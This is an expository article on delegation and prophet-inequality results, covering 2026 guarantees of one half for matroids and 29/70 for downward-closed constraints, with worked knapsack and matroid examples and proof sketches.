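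Banihashem and colleagues were the first to prove that the principal can secure a constant share of the benchmark for every downward-closed constraint, with a guarantee of 0.1098. They split the benchmark into the value from exceptionally valuable single items and the value from all the others. If the exceptional items contribute more, the principal can capture enough of their value by setting a high threshold for individual items. Otherwise the value is usually spread over many items and the total of the best set is fairly predictable, so the principal can demand a fixed fraction of that total.

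### Reserving a place for the risky item

In November 2026, Hamed Abdi, Kiarash Banihashem, Mohammad Taghi Hajiaghayi and Danny Mittal improved both guarantees in two papers. The first, *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation*, raises the guarantee for matroids from 1/4 to 1/2. No rule can guarantee more for all matroids, because choosing a single item is a special case. The researchers developed the paper's results in long exchanges with OpenAI's model Astra and formalised them in the proof checker Lean.

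The example has three items, and the principal can have any two of them. The risky item is worth 12 to the principal with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise, and it is always worth 1 to the agent. The other two items are safe, and each is worth 1 to the principal and 2 to the agent.

| What the principal accepts | Risky item worth 12 | Risky item worthless | Expected value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
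| Any two items | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the risky item | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| At most one safe item, plus the risky item if it is worth 12 | 13 | 1 | 4 |
| *Full-information benchmark* | 13 | 2 | 4.75 |

If the principal accepts any two items, the agent proposes two safe ones and she gets 2. If she allows only one safe item, the agent has no better use for the second place, so he adds the risky item whenever it is valuable. She gets 1 less when the risky item is worthless, but her expected payoff doubles.

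No deterministic rule does better here. If she accepts the two safe items together, he always proposes them. If she does not, she gets at most 13 when the risky item is valuable and at most 1 when it is not, so she averages at most 4.

The proof of the general guarantee shows that even the least valuable maximal acceptable set is worth enough on average. The guarantee therefore holds for any preferences the agent might have, and there is no need to predict which set he will choose.

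For example, when at most k items can be chosen, the principal uses one threshold t, set so that the items' total expected excess over t equals kt. Let q be the probability that fewer than k items pass.

- With probability 1 − q, at least k items pass. Every maximal set then contains k items worth at least t each. This contributes at least (1 − q)kt to her expected payoff.
- If fewer than k items *other than* item i pass, there is room for item i whenever it passes, and every maximal set contains it. She then collects its full excess over t. This condition does not depend on xᵢ and holds with probability at least q, so the excesses contribute at least qkt in total.

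Together these add up to at least kt. The benchmark is at most k times the threshold plus the total expected excess, which sum to 2kt, so she gets at least half the benchmark. When k = 1, this is the single-item argument.

In other matroids, different groups of items may compete for different places, so one threshold may not suit them all. Shin cites a result of Feldman, Svensson and Zenklusen that item-specific thresholds alone cannot guarantee a constant share for every matroid.

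The 2026 rule therefore also reserves places. For each group of items, it calculates the threshold at which the group's total expected excess equals the threshold times the number of places the group can fill. It reserves places for the group with the highest threshold first, then repeats the calculation for the remaining items and places.

In the example, the risky item comes first. Its threshold solves ¼(12 − t) = t, so t = 2.4. The two safe items then share the one remaining place, and their threshold solves 2(1 − t) = t, so t = 2/3. The principal can check a proposal by looking only at the items in it, without knowing what the agent left out or how much he values anything.

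She does need him to value every item at least a little. If the risky item were worth nothing to him, he could propose one safe item and leave the other place empty, and the rule that earned her 4 might then earn her only 1. Any positive value, however small, prevents this because he then gains by adding any acceptable item. Without this assumption, no guarantee is possible if he breaks ties against her, just as with a single item.

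### Why a budget rules out one half

The second paper, by Abdi and colleagues, shows that the principal cannot secure half under some downward-closed constraints. Their example is a knapsack with five items and a capacity of 3.

| Item | Weight | Value to the agent | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 9 one time in three, else nothing |
| B | 2 | 2 | 9 one time in three, else nothing |
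| E | 2 | 4 | always 3 |
| C | 3 | 8 | always 10 |
| J | 3 | at most 1 | 900 one time in a hundred, else nothing |

Items C and J each fill the knapsack alone. Otherwise the principal can have A with B, A with E, or any one of the three. With full information she would take J when it is worth 900. When it is worthless, she would take A and B if both are valuable (18), A and E if only A is (12), and C if A is worthless (10). The benchmark is

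9 + 0.99 × (18/9 + 12 × 2/9 + 10 × 2/3) = 20.22.

The agent likes C best, then A with E, then A with B. He likes J least and proposes it only when nothing else is acceptable, whatever it is worth to her. In those cases it gives her 9 on average. A deterministic rule falls into one of three cases:

- **She accepts C.** He always proposes it, and she gets 10.
- **She refuses C but accepts A with E when A is worth 9.** He proposes this pair whenever A is valuable, and she gets 12. Otherwise nothing besides J is worth more than 9 to her, so she expects at most 9. Her average is at most ⅓ × 12 + ⅔ × 9 = 10.
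- **She refuses both.** Apart from J, only A with B can now give her more than 9, and only when both are valuable, which happens one time in nine. Her average is at most 1/9 × 18 + 8/9 × 9 = 10.

She therefore gets at most 10, or 49.5% of the benchmark. In the second case, she would like to refuse A with E when B is also valuable, so that the agent offers her 18 instead of 12. But she cannot see what B is worth, because it is not in the proposal.

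If C and J were the only items, the benchmark would be 18.9 and she would still get 10, or 53% of it. The other three items raise the benchmark by 1.32 without letting her get more. She also can't reserve a place for J, as she did for the risky item in the matroid example, because J takes up the whole knapsack.

Accepting proposals with some probability hardly helps. J can be worth so little to the agent that he prefers even a small chance of getting something else. Abdi and colleagues prove that no randomised rule can guarantee more than 30/61, or about 49.2%, even if the principal knows exactly how much the agent values each item. With a larger, computer-assisted family of examples, they lower this limit below 48.105%.

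### What the principal can still guarantee

Abdi and colleagues also prove that some deterministic rule always secures more than 29/70 of the benchmark, or about 41.4%. The guarantee holds for every downward-closed constraint, including matchings and intersections of several matroids.

| Constraint | Guarantee in 2020 | Guarantee in 2025 | Guarantee in 2026 | Upper limit for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
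| Matroid | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Knapsack | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.414 | 0.492 |
| Any downward-closed constraint | none | 0.110 | 0.414 | 0.481 |

They first give a simpler rule that secures 3/10. The principal accepts any feasible set worth at least z to her in total. Let W be the value of the best feasible set, so that the benchmark is E[W], and let e(z) be the total expected excess of the individual items over z. Her expected payoff is then at least

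z × P(W ≥ z) + e(z) × P(W < z).

The first term is there because the principal gets at least z whenever some feasible set reaches z. The second comes from items the agent needs to reach z. If no feasible set reaches z without item i, every acceptable proposal contains item i, so she collects all of its excess.

Let K be the largest value this formula gives for any suitable threshold. Then for any z above K, the probability that W is at least z is at most K/z, since otherwise a threshold of z would give more than K. This bound alone still allows the average of W to be far larger than K.

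The second part of the proof rules that out by limiting how much W can vary. If every item's value is capped at 1.5K, the variance of the best set's value is at most 1.5K times its average. If this average were 10K, the standard deviation would be at most 3.9K, so W would reach 5K at least 62% of the time. A threshold of 5K would then yield more than 3K, which contradicts the choice of K. A more careful calculation, which also counts the value above the cap, shows that the benchmark is less than 10K/3.

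A single threshold on the total can fail because the agent may use several moderate items to displace one outstanding item. Some acceptable sets may also be worth far more than the threshold requires, and the 3/10 proof mostly leaves this excess uncounted. The better rules therefore also accept any single item above a separate cut-off, and they cap each item's value when adding up a set. Some accept a set at the lower of two levels only if removing any one item would take its total below that level.

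Abdi and colleagues prove the 29/70 figure by contradiction. They suppose that no rule of this kind earns more than that share, in which case each rule implies an inequality about how the value of the best set is distributed. An exact computer calculation shows that these inequalities cannot all hold at once, so at least one rule earns more than 29/70.

This proves that a good rule exists but does not give the principal a fast way to find it. If each item has finitely many possible values, she can find a rule that earns more than 29/70 by calculating what each rule guarantees, one after another. Abdi and colleagues make no claim about how long this takes. The threshold for the 3/10 guarantee is much easier to use, because once she knows the set is feasible, she can check a proposal with one addition and one comparison.
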